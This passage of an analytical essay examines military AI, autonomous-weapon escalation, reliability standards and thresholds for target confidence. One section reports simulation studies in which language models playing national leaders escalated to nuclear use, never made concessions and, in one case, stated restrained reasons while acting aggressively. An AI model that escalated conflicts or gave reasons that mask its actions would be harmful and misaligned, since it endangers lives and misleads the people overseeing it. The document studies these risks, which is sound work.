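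Two opposing weapon systems could escalate a fight in a similar way. Suppose each answers every attack with 1.5 attacks on average, and each reply takes five seconds. If neither side runs out of ammunition, one mistaken shot grows into a volley of about 11 attacks after 30 seconds and about 130 after a minute. If each system instead answers with 0.8 attacks on average, the exchange dies out after about five attacks in total. Each side may regard its own setting as a reasonable defence. No publicly known battle has escalated this way, and armies rarely let weapons retaliate without orders. But commanders who expect a very fast enemy have a reason to allow it.

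Enemies have no exchange to impose a pause on them both, and they cannot easily agree to pause. Each would have to trust the other to stop, and whoever stopped first might be hit while waiting. Neither could easily check the settings in the other's software. The winning side would also have little wish to pause, and the losing side could use the time to reload. Ordinary diplomacy is far too slow to help. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's complaint to Carter about the alarm of November 1979 came five days later.

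An army can reduce the risk that a machine's mistake widens a war, without any agreement, by programming its weapons to respond with less force than was used against them or by requiring a person to approve any retaliation. Either measure weakens its defence when the attack is real.

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system that could pass launch orders to missiles if contact with the leadership was lost and nuclear weapons were exploding, though a few officers in a bunker remained part of the process. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats Perimeter as a precedent and warns that automated launch decisions may appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, though it grants that AI might decide more rationally than people. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear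 use.

### Language models in simulated crises

AI can also widen a war by giving bad advice. Several researchers have tested this by letting language models play national leaders.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises its design. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented nations, and another model described the consequences. The five could negotiate, trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All of them escalated, sometimes with little warning. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most occasionally chose extreme violence.

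In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

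In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached a given level of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
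| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne also built machine error into the games. With a small probability, the computer replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that player knew about the accident, while the opponent saw an attack and had to guess the intention behind it. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents. In one, the model chose a nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident turned the campaign into a full strategic attack.

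After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model made a concession, even when it was losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, so a model that shows restraint in one test may not in another.

A larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had less alarming results. It tested models on single decisions instead of long games. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models answered every version of each scenario five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

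The variation in the answers is more worrying. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though just the order of the options had changed, so a military staff that asks a model once learns rather little about what it would advise if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

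Not every study finds hawkish models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with people in four simulations of real crises. The models' choices were similar to people's at first but then diverged. The models' justifications mostly cited stability and cooperation. This is only mildly reassuring, since a model's stated reasons can emphasize restraint while its actions escalate the conflict, as GPT-5.2's did in Payne's games.

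These simulations can't show how often a real government would go to war on a model's advice. Payne's players had to win a game, and in some scenarios losing at the deadline was final. The accidents could only make matters worse. No people played the same games, so there is no human rate to compare with the 95%. A real leader hears from several advisers, can ask for the radar to be checked, and is afraid of dying. Orders also pass through officers who may hesitate, as Petrov did.

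The escalation may come from the design of the war game rather than from the model playing it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that its source is still unknown. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, adds that a language model acting as referee can push a simulated crisis towards war, because it decides what each ambiguous action leads to. Matlin concludes that war games are useful for exposing a model's failures but cannot establish that it is safe to rely on. That seems right, because the simulations are good evidence that models can escalate after an accident but weak evidence of how often a real command would let them.

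### When the loss is only a machine

Some people think that uncrewed weapons make escalation less likely. If a drone is shot down, no pilot is killed or captured, so leaders find it easier not to retaliate.

There is evidence that countries show more restraint when the aircraft they lose has no crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump prepared to strike Iranian targets but called off the attack, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that security professionals in war games also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

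But this restraint depends on what the weapon hits rather than what fires it. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the United States responded with strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That attack was deliberate, but if an uncrewed boat sank a coastguard cutter by mistake, the fact that the boat had no crew would be little comfort to the dead sailors' families. The argument also doesn't apply when a false warning makes leaders believe that millions of their people are about to die.

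Drones can also encourage risk-taking because losing one kills no crew. Players in Lin-Greenberg's war games were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into dangerous places. If using drones halves the chance that an incident leads to retaliation but triples the number of incidents, the expected number of retaliations rises by half.

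## How reliable a system should be before it is used

Bringsjord and colleagues covered the third premise in one sentence. They wrote that the need to know that a robot will behave ethically rises with the stakes, for reasons they thought "should be clear". They gave the example of a hospital robot that could end a patient's life by taking certain forbidden actions, and considered it plainly imprudent to use such a robot before someone had established that it would not take them.

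The reasons for this premise are fairly clear, but it leaves open how fast the need for reliability grows and whether anything less than a guarantee is ever enough. Something less has to be enough, because no engineer can reduce a physical machine's failure rate to zero. A sensor can crack even if the software has been proved correct. A workable version of the premise therefore has to specify how rare a failure should be.

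### A fixed limit on expected harm

The simplest rule limits the average number of deaths that people will accept. Let p be the probability of a failure on one mission, h the number of people the failure would kill, and B the limit. The rule is then

p × h ≤ B

For a fixed limit B on the average number of deaths per mission, a failure that would kill a thousand times as many people has to be a thousand times rarer. Suppose B is one death in 10,000 missions. A small drone that kills one person when it fails can then fail at most once in 10,000 missions, while a system that kills 1,000 people when it fails can fail at most once in 10 million.

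A strict limit on failures per mission can still allow many deaths if an army flies many missions. If a small drone has a failure that kills one person every 10,000 missions on average, and a larger system has one that kills 1,000 people every 10 million, an army that flies each system 1,000 times a day can expect the drone to kill someone about every ten days and the larger system to kill 1,000 people about once in 27 years. Each system would cause an average of about 37 deaths a year. If the army doubles its missions, it has to halve the failure rate to keep yearly deaths the same.

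The rule also assumes that both systems do equal good. An air-defence battery that protects a city from missiles may deserve a larger B than a drone that hunts supply trucks, because people in the city would die without the battery. So the premise that a system with more harmful failures needs a lower failure rate holds only when other things, including the good each system does, are equal.

### When one large disaster counts for more

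Many people would still object more to the second system, which kills nobody for decades and then 1,000 people in a night. They can express this by raising h to a power a that is greater than one:

p × hᵃ ≤ B

If the acceptable failure rate falls with the square of the number of people killed, a failure that kills 1,000 people has to be a million times rarer than one that kills a single person. If a system whose failure would kill one person is allowed to fail once in 10,000 missions, a system whose failure would kill 1,000 could fail only once in 10 billion.

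Aversion this strong can lead to more deaths. If one weapon kills one civilian in every 100 missions and another kills 1,000 civilians once in a million missions, the second kills a tenth as many people on average but scores 100 times worse under the squared rule. A commander who follows the rule will choose the first weapon, which kills ten times as many people on average, and the families of the additional victims could fairly object.

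A large disaster can cause further deaths by overwhelming hospitals or provoking retaliation. This is the usual argument for extra aversion to large disasters, but those deaths belong in h, the expected number of deaths from a failure. If a failure kills 1,000 people in one night and carries a 1% chance of a war that kills 100,000 more, then h is 1,000 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 2,000.

Requiring a tenfold safety margin for failures that nobody has observed seems easier to defend than weighting each failure by the square of its death toll, because the rates of rare failures are so uncertain. Testers can check a failure rate of one in 100 by flying a drone several hundred times, but they cannot check a rate of one in 10 million that way. Their estimate for a rare disaster may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and it will probably be too low because it leaves out the faults that nobody thought of.

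### What aviation regulators require

Aircraft engineers have worked for decades with the rule that the more severe a failure would be, the less likely it must be. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, advised designers to make major failures "improbable" and catastrophic ones "extremely improbable". Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments* gives the European limits for new electric aircraft that will carry passengers over cities. A minor failure may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one at most once in a billion.

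The limit of one failure per billion flight hours comes from a broader safety target, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. That target is less than one accident in 10 million flight hours from failures of any of the aircraft's systems. Engineers assume that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident in a large aircraft, and they divide the target equally among them. The one-in-a-billion limit therefore applies to one kind of failure in one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year could meet the overall target and still have a fatal accident about every three years.

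This reasoning counts accidents one aircraft at a time. That is reasonable for airliners, which seldom crash together, but not for a thousand drones that share software, because one fault could make them all fail at once. Under the proportional rule, such a fault has to be 1,000 times rarer than one that makes a single machine fail.

Regulators use design rules as well as failure probabilities. The FAA told designers to assume that single failures will happen and to make sure the aircraft can still fly on and land. Designers should also assume that a second failure follows on the same flight, unless the combination is extremely improbable. The FAA's revised guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, covers how engineers should justify the assumptions and data behind their calculations. A drone maker could adopt the single-failure rule without calculating any probabilities.

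### What the United States requires of nuclear weapons

The strictest published limits concern accidental nuclear explosions. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the probability that an American warhead detonates before it receives the proper signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In an accident, such as a plane crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million. If the warhead's ordinary explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

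One in a billion per lifetime is far stricter than one in a billion per hour. If a warhead stays in service for 30 years, the limit is about one in 260 trillion per hour, roughly 26 million times stricter than the aviation target for a whole aircraft. Yet a detonation that killed 200,000 people in a city would be only 1,000 times worse than a crash that killed 200, and even the squared rule would account for a factor of one million.

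Part of this surely reflects a very strong aversion to catastrophe, but a stored warhead is also easier to make safe than an airliner. It doesn't have to operate while in storage, so its designers can concentrate on keeping electricity away from the detonators. They put a barrier around the critical parts, with two independent switches that each open only to a unique signal. A person has to enter one of those signals, because the designers are not allowed to store it in the weapon. Other parts are built to break early in a fire or crash, and the warhead cannot detonate without them.

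The Department of Defense distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a weapon works when it should. A warhead that fails to explode on command is unreliable but safe. Designers of autonomous weapons can apply this distinction by making sure that faults leave the weapon unable to fire. Their job is much harder than that of warhead designers, though, because an autonomous weapon has to decide repeatedly whether to fire as its surroundings change, and engineers cannot describe a civilian as completely as they can describe an electrical signal.

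### The American military's risk table

For most other equipment, the American military uses a much coarser scale, set out in the Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Engineers rate each hazard for severity and probability, then look up the risk level in a table, which NDIA, an American defence industry association, reproduced in a briefing.

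| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The standard rates a catastrophic hazard as at least a medium risk, however improbable it is. Engineers can remove that rating only by eliminating the hazard, and the standard has a separate category for eliminated hazards. Someone with the proper authority must also accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it, a requirement the Pentagon introduced in 2007.

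The Pentagon's risk table follows the principle that worse failures must be rarer, but its highest severity category, "catastrophic", includes any hazard that could cause even one death. A fault that might kill one technician therefore gets the same rating as an equally probable fault that might kill 5,000 civilians. This is a serious gap for weapons that can repeat an error or fail together. The Pentagon could easily add columns for 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths.

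### Who is exposed, and who agreed to it

A limit on expected deaths treats everyone at risk the same. Lin and colleagues thought that acceptable risk also depends on who is in danger. Their factors are whether people consent to the risk and understand it, which population it affects, how serious and how probable the harm is, and who decides that the risk is acceptable. For example, people object more to second-hand smoke than to smoking, even if it is less dangerous, because passive smokers never agreed to the risk.

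Lin and colleagues expected the safety standard for civilians near a battlefield to be quite high. These civilians have not agreed to any risk, whereas airline passengers choose to fly and benefit from it. Soldiers accept some danger from their own army's weapons, though they usually have no right to refuse.

They did not think consent settles whether an army may use a robot, because the law of war has never given civilians a right to know how much danger they are in. Trying to explain the danger to them might even look like a threat. That is a fair answer to anyone who would ban every weapon that civilians have not agreed to, but the lack of consent is still a good reason to set B lower for civilians than for the soldiers who use the weapon.

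Lin and colleagues also considered three ways to decide what risk is acceptable. They rejected leaving it to each individual, since people differ too much in how they feel about risk and civilians get no say. They also had doubts about asking what a reasonable person would accept. They preferred to rely on evidence and expert testimony, although this leads to what they call the first-generation problem, in which the clearest evidence that a robot is too dangerous may be the first deaths it causes. To address this, they proposed long, realistic testing, first in places without people and then in harder conditions. They would allow an army to use the robot once tests indicated that its mistakes were, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's.

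### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

That last test is close to the standard of the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who wants a machine that does better than people rather than one that never errs. Lin and colleagues adopted this aim in 2008. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to be imperfect but more ethical than human soldiers can be. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no fear or anger. It may eventually have better sensors than a soldier's eyes and ears, and it could report crimes by the soldiers around it.

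Arkin's evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a US Army survey in Iraq. The survey questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. In both groups, 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

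These numbers are a poor benchmark for a weapon, although they are bad and people may well have understated their own misconduct. Most of the numbers measure attitudes, and the 10% who admitted mistreating a non-combatant included people who had kicked someone or damaged property without need. Nobody can calculate from the survey how often a soldier unlawfully kills a civilian, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. Arkin also conceded that it was too early to tell whether the research would succeed, and listed telling civilians from combatants among the unsolved problems.

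*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) goes further than Arkin. It argues that states are obliged to use autonomous weapons once these follow the law of war as well as human-operated weapons, such as today's drones, do on average. In its view, autonomous weapons would spare soldiers psychological harm and the guilt of wrongful killing.

The public may want military robots to meet a higher ethical standard than soldiers. Moshkina and Arkin (2007), in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, asked 430 people what standard such robots should meet. Of these, 66% wanted a higher standard than for soldiers, 32% wanted the same one and 2% a lower one. The respondents had volunteered, and more than half had done robotics research, so the figures do not represent any country's population. But even those with military experience favoured the higher standard,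 by 58% to 39%.

### The Vincennes and ordinary mistakes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Arkin cites the USS Vincennes's shootdown of an airliner as a case in which "scenario fulfilment" probably played a part. People under stress fit new information to what they already expect and neglect whatever contradicts it. Arkin argues that robots need not have this weakness. The Vincennes case supports his argument, because the crew misjudged the aircraft even though the ship's computer had the right data. But in 2003 the Patriot computer labelled a British jet as a missile, and the crew believed it. Neither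 case establishes whether people or machines are better at identifying aircraft, but the Vincennes case does show that soldiers cannot be defended on the grounds that human errors stay small.

Much of Arkin's other evidence is about anger and cruelty. Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, a paper for the American research organisation CNA, focuses more on honest mistakes. Human soldiers in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen made decisions that inadvertently killed civilians. In Pakistan, the United States carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified people because the available information suggested that they belonged to a militant group. Some of those strikes hit non-combatants, including several hostages.

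This difference matters for Arkin's case because removing emotion prevents only some of the harm to civilians, and possibly the smaller part. A robot without anger will not beat a prisoner in revenge for a dead friend, but it can still attack a hostage if its information suggests the hostage is a militant, as a calm officer did. Lewis warns that machine learning could make signature strikes worse by hiding the reasons for choosing a target.

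Lewis also asks less of machines than the philosopher Robert Sparrow does. According to Lewis, Sparrow thinks a weapon must distinguish civilians perfectly, because people expect soldiers never to target them. Lewis answers that soldiers do not meet that expectation, and would require a machine to pose less risk to civilians than a soldier would in the same setting. The setting matters because a machine may easily tell a very fast missile from an airliner and still be unable to tell an insurgent from a resident who keeps a gun for self-defence. In practice, Lewis and Sparrow are closer than this suggests. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow thought that using such weapons to attack infantry or insurgents in cities was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future, but he did not find that the usual objections rule out narrow roles against particular targets.

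A single reliability score would mislead the people who rely on it, because a weapon's reliability depends on where it is used and who uses it. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory but often jams in a sandy desert, unless a trained marine keeps cleaning it. The fair comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones, in the same place and for the same task. This makes Arkin's standard harder to apply, since an army would have to repeat the comparison for every new use.

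### Equal averages and unequal disasters

An army could do all this and find that its robots kill as many civilians, on average, as its soldiers would. The robots could still cause a much worse disaster than the soldiers, as in the example of the 1,000 drones with a single shared fault. Yet they would pass the test that Lin and colleagues set, and according to the APA blog's argument, the army would have to use them.

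Everyday safety records also do not show how likely a major accident is. Lewis recalls that Tony Hayward made safety the top priority when he became head of the oil company BP in 2007. Employees had to put lids on their coffee cups when walking and were not allowed to text while driving. Three years later, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico.

A better comparison between robots and soldiers would count large failures separately. The army could estimate how often soldiers doing the same task kill more than, for example, 100 civilians through a single error, and require that its robots do so less often. This standard would not be impossibly high, because people make such errors too. In 1988, a US Navy cruiser mistakenly shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. But robots that share software could match soldiers on average and still fail this test badly, because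 one fault could affect many of them at once.

### Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels

Engineers have a method for deciding how much failure is acceptable, which the philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) apply to weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They call the reliability required of a system its "tolerance level". This level is set by weighing the system's cost and value against the expected losses from failure and who will bear them.

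In the first example, the tolerance level for a bridge might require it to last 100 years at temperatures from −20 to 50 degrees and to carry vehicles of up to five tons. The driver is to blame if the bridge collapses under a seven-ton truck, and the builder is to blame if it collapses because he put too much sand in the concrete. But if the worst rain in 300 years brings it down, it may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

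A malaria drug is a closer match for a weapon. Doctors cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether the drug causes them too often, for example in more than one patient in 1,000. Similarly, one wrongful death does not prove that a type of robot causes such deaths more often than its limit allows. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to set the limit, test each type and license it only for stated uses. Anyone who then builds the robot badly or uses it outside those conditions is to blame for the resulting deaths.

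One proposal sets two conditions, and whichever is stricter applies. The robots must expose the other side's civilians to less risk than an all-human army would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. The second condition is more demanding than Arkin's standard, because an army would have to keep improving a robot even after it posed slightly less risk to those civilians than human soldiers do.

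Critics object that any risk above zero is unfair, because a rich country that sends robots protects its own soldiers and leaves the danger to foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously and use a borrowed example to explain why. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will die on average. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces the average to 20 deaths. Another reduces it to 11 but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Many people find the second policy wrong even though it saves more lives, because it sacrifices some people for others.

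Simpson and Müller answer that robots which meet the first condition do not sacrifice anyone in this way. Civilians in a war are already in danger from human soldiers, and the robots would reduce that danger. The soldiers gain more than the civilians, but both gain. Simpson and Müller compare this to building a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam adds the risk that it could collapse, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown overall.

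This is convincing for the average villager, but the two conditions miss the risk of everyone dying at once. Suppose 1,000 people live in the valley and floods drown two of them in a typical year. A dam that stops these floods but collapses once in 1,000 years, drowning everyone, would halve each villager's yearly risk from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. It would also make it possible for the whole village to die in one night. Each villager might reasonably accept the dam for their own sake and still worry about it for the village. Simpson and Müller's first condition is about the risk to individuals, so it does not distinguish scattered deaths from simultaneous ones.

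Robots can also spread risk unevenly among civilians. A program that cannot recognise green ambulances might make most people in a city safer while putting ambulance crews in more danger than human soldiers would. This resembles the policy that sacrifices a million people. Simpson and Müller's reasoning implies that regulators should check the first condition for each group that a fault might single out. Regulators should also limit the chance of very large failures, and a tolerance level can easily include such a limit.

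### What waiting costs

Testing military robots thoroughly takes time. If they would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, each year of delay means civilian deaths that the robots would have prevented. This is the best objection to requiring strong evidence of reliability before robots are used, and it is sometimes right.

In a hypothetical task, soldiers kill 100 civilians a year and a new robot would kill 80, so each year of further testing leads to 20 more deaths. The robot is assumed to have a 1% chance of a hidden fault that will cause one disaster during its service. Each year of testing has an 80% chance of finding the fault if it is still there. The table shows the deaths from delay plus the expected deaths from the fault, for three sizes of disaster.

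| Deaths if the fault strikes | No further testing | One year | Two years | Three years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 30 | 42 | 60 | 80 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 220 | 80 | 68 | 82 |

If the worst the robot can do is kill 80 people, the army should use it at once. If the fault could kill 5,000, one year of testing is best, and if it could kill 100,000, three years is best. The premise therefore holds despite the objection about delay, since even someone who counts every life lost to waiting will want more assurance for a system that could do more harm. The objection does show that a guarantee is too much to demand, because in every row more testing eventually loses more lives than it saves.

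The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of a hidden fault. If the chance were 0.1%, the middle system would also be ready for immediate use, with five expected deaths compared with 21 if it were first tested for a year. Nobody knows this probability for a new weapon, and its makers have a strong incentive to underestimate it.

Before testing, an army does not know whether its robot kills fewer civilians than its soldiers do. If the robot is equally likely to save 20 people a year or to kill 20 more, delaying its use causes no additional deaths on average, and the army can find out which is true by testing it. People who argue that delay will lead to more deaths tend to assume that the robot kills fewer civilians, which is what the tests are meant to determine.

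How much testing is needed also depends on whose lives count. Suppose the robot would save 200 of the army's own soldiers each year as well as the 20 civilians. If all these lives count equally, a year of delay means 220 more deaths, so the army should use the middle system at once and test the largest for only one year instead of three. Many commanders would reason this way. Simpson and Müller would not allow this where it leaves foreign civilians in more danger than a human army would, because they reject the idea that soldiers may protect themselves by shifting risk to civilians.

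An army can usually introduce robots gradually, starting with tasks in which a failure would do little harm. Simpson and Müller suggest air-to-air combat, underwater warfare and nearly uninhabited land. The army can also limit how many attacks each robot makes and how many robots are deployed at once, which moves a system from the bottom row of the table towards the top. The robots then begin saving lives in those places straight away, while testers keep looking for faults that would make them too dangerous to use in a city.

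## How sure a system should be of a target before it strikes

An army that has tested a drone and accepted its failure rate still has to decide how sure the drone must be before each attack. Suppose tests have shown that a drone attacks a wrong target on at most one mission in 10,000. At dusk its camera picks up a figure with what could be a rifle or a hoe over one shoulder, and the software estimates a 70% chance that the figure is a fighter. System assurance is high but target confidence is low, so the drone should hold fire. Its good record depends on holding fire in such cases, because a drone that attacked every such figure would be wrong three times in ten.

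### The threshold

Let p be the probability that the target may lawfully be attacked, W the harm of striking a wrong target, and M the loss from sparing a right one. A strike has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and holding fire has an expected cost of pM. Striking is the cheaper option when

(1 − p)W < pM

Adding pW to both sides gives W < p(W + M), so the condition is

p > W / (W + M)

If W equals M, the drone needs to be more than 50% sure. If W is 9 times M, it needs to be more than 90% sure, and if W is 99 times M, more than 99%.

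M is what the army loses by leaving the target alone this time. It is large when a fighter is about to fire on a patrol and small when the same fighter is asleep in a house that the army can watch for a week, so the army should be much surer before bombing the house. W also depends on more than the number of deaths. Someone who thinks that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death will set W above M even when one life is at stake on each side.

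Bystanders raise the threshold because a strike harms them whether or not the target is the right one. If B is the expected harm to them, the cost of striking becomes (1 − p)W + B, and the condition becomes

p > (W + B) / (W + M)

With W at 9 times M, the threshold moves as follows.

| Expected harm to bystanders | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Half of M | 95% |
| Nine tenths of M | 99% |
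| Equal to M or more | No confidence is enough |

In the last row, the strike would do at least as much harm as good even if the target were certainly a fighter. That case falls under the legal rule of proportionality.

The formula assumes that the only choices are to strike or to spare, but a drone can often look again. Suppose W is 9 times M, the drone is 95% sure, and a second look would show for certain whether the target is real but give a real target a 10% chance of escaping. Striking at once has an expected loss of 0.45M. Looking again has an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.1M, or about 0.1M. The drone should therefore look again, even though it has passed the 90% threshold. The threshold is the minimum confidence for striking when the drone cannot learn more without an unreasonable loss.

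### The rule of doubt and the duty to verify

Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions with 174 member states, has rules for verifying targets and for handling doubt. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, where feasible means practicable in the circumstances. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". The corresponding rule for objects covers only those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship.

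States disagree about how much doubt rules out an attack. The legal scholar Adil Haque set out the main interpretations in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*.

| Who holds the reading | Doubt that rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| The Netherlands and Spain | Any doubt |
| France and the United Kingdom | Substantial doubt, unless holding fire would endanger the commander's troops or military position |
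| The International Committee of the Red Cross | It varies: slight doubt may be enough if the target has little military value and civilians have much to lose |
| Many leading military lawyers | As much as would make a reasonable attacker hold back |

The Red Cross reading is close to a verbal statement of the formula. The Dutch reading sets the threshold near 100%, which is harder to apply to a machine than to a person. A soldier can sincerely report having no doubt, but a programmer has to enter a number. Recognition software can practically never justify 100% confidence, so a drone programmed to follow the rule literally would practically never fire. The treaty does not specify whether 99% or 99.99% would count as "no doubt".

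Haque tested the readings of the rule on a real strike. On 21 September 2015, aircraft of the American-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family in Mosul, Iraq, killing four people. Intelligence reports, the latest from August, had placed Islamic State in a neighbouring building. Drone footage of the homes, 95 minutes in all over three days, showed unarmed men opening a gate for cars, but no women or children. In its review, the coalition took the gate as a sign of "access control" and found the targeting process sound. Haque thought the strike failed every reading, though parts of the review remain secret.

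His main complaint was about the evidence. Men opening a gate fit a military headquarters, but they also fit a family home. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the point exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if military ÷ chance of the evidence if civilian)

Suppose analysts think a building is equally likely to be a headquarters or a home, and a short recording would show only men at the gate for 90% of headquarters and 80% of homes. A recording that shows only men then raises their confidence that the building is a headquarters from 50% to just 53%. If they ask only whether the recording is consistent with a headquarters, they will feel much surer. A targeting program can make the same mistake if its designers have it look for signs of a military target without considering how common those signs are among civilians.

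The United States has not joined Protocol I. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon rejected any legal presumption that people are civilians, arguing that it might demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow (The Intercept, 2015). The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Its general counsel announced in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon also added a section on the duty to verify targets, which the first edition had not discussed.

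Some military lawyers disliked the change. One wrote in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* that doubt almost always exists in targeting, and that a lawyer can't usefully tell a commander to presume someone is a civilian without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. That is a good reason to state a standard, but not to drop the presumption. The need for a standard becomes more pressing as software does more of the targeting. The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, according to Bloomberg.

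### The "near certainty" policy

The United States has sometimes adopted a stricter standard as policy. In May 2013 President Obama signed rules for strikes on suspected terrorists outside areas of active hostilities. According to PBS, they required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not kill or injure non-combatants. In the terms used above, the first requirement concerns p and the second concerns B. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans.

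The first Trump administration replaced these rules with instructions that kept near certainty for women and children but allowed a lower standard, "reasonable certainty", for adult civilian men (Common Dreams, 2021). The lower standard is hard to justify because it counts a man's sex against him twice. Men are more likely than women to be fighters, but an analyst already takes this into account when estimating whether a particular man is one.

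In October 2022, President Biden restored the standard of near certainty that a strike won't harm civilians and required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, according to Kokotakis (2023). Nobody had said publicly what near certainty meant in practice. Just Security noted that a recent strike in Somalia under the standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty, and that a president could override the policy without the public knowing. One casualty doesn't show that anyone misapplied the rule, because if near certainty means 95%, up to one strike in 20 could harm civilians even when everyone follows it.

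The second Trump administration has instead lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target, according to current and former security personnel interviewed by Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. It also went ahead with cuts to the civilian-risk teams, although Central Command had warned in early 2025 that they would mean "an increased risk of target misidentification", according to a memo quoted in ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026).

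Just Security's *"Reasonable Certainty" vs "Near Certainty" in Military Targeting* argues that in the situations the policy covered, the law of war may itself demand a standard nearly as strict as near certainty. Most other accounts treat near certainty as far stricter than the law. The formula supports the article's view because away from a battlefield, nobody is under fire and the army can usually keep watching, so M is small and the threshold is high.

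### Haque and Lazar on killing under uncertainty

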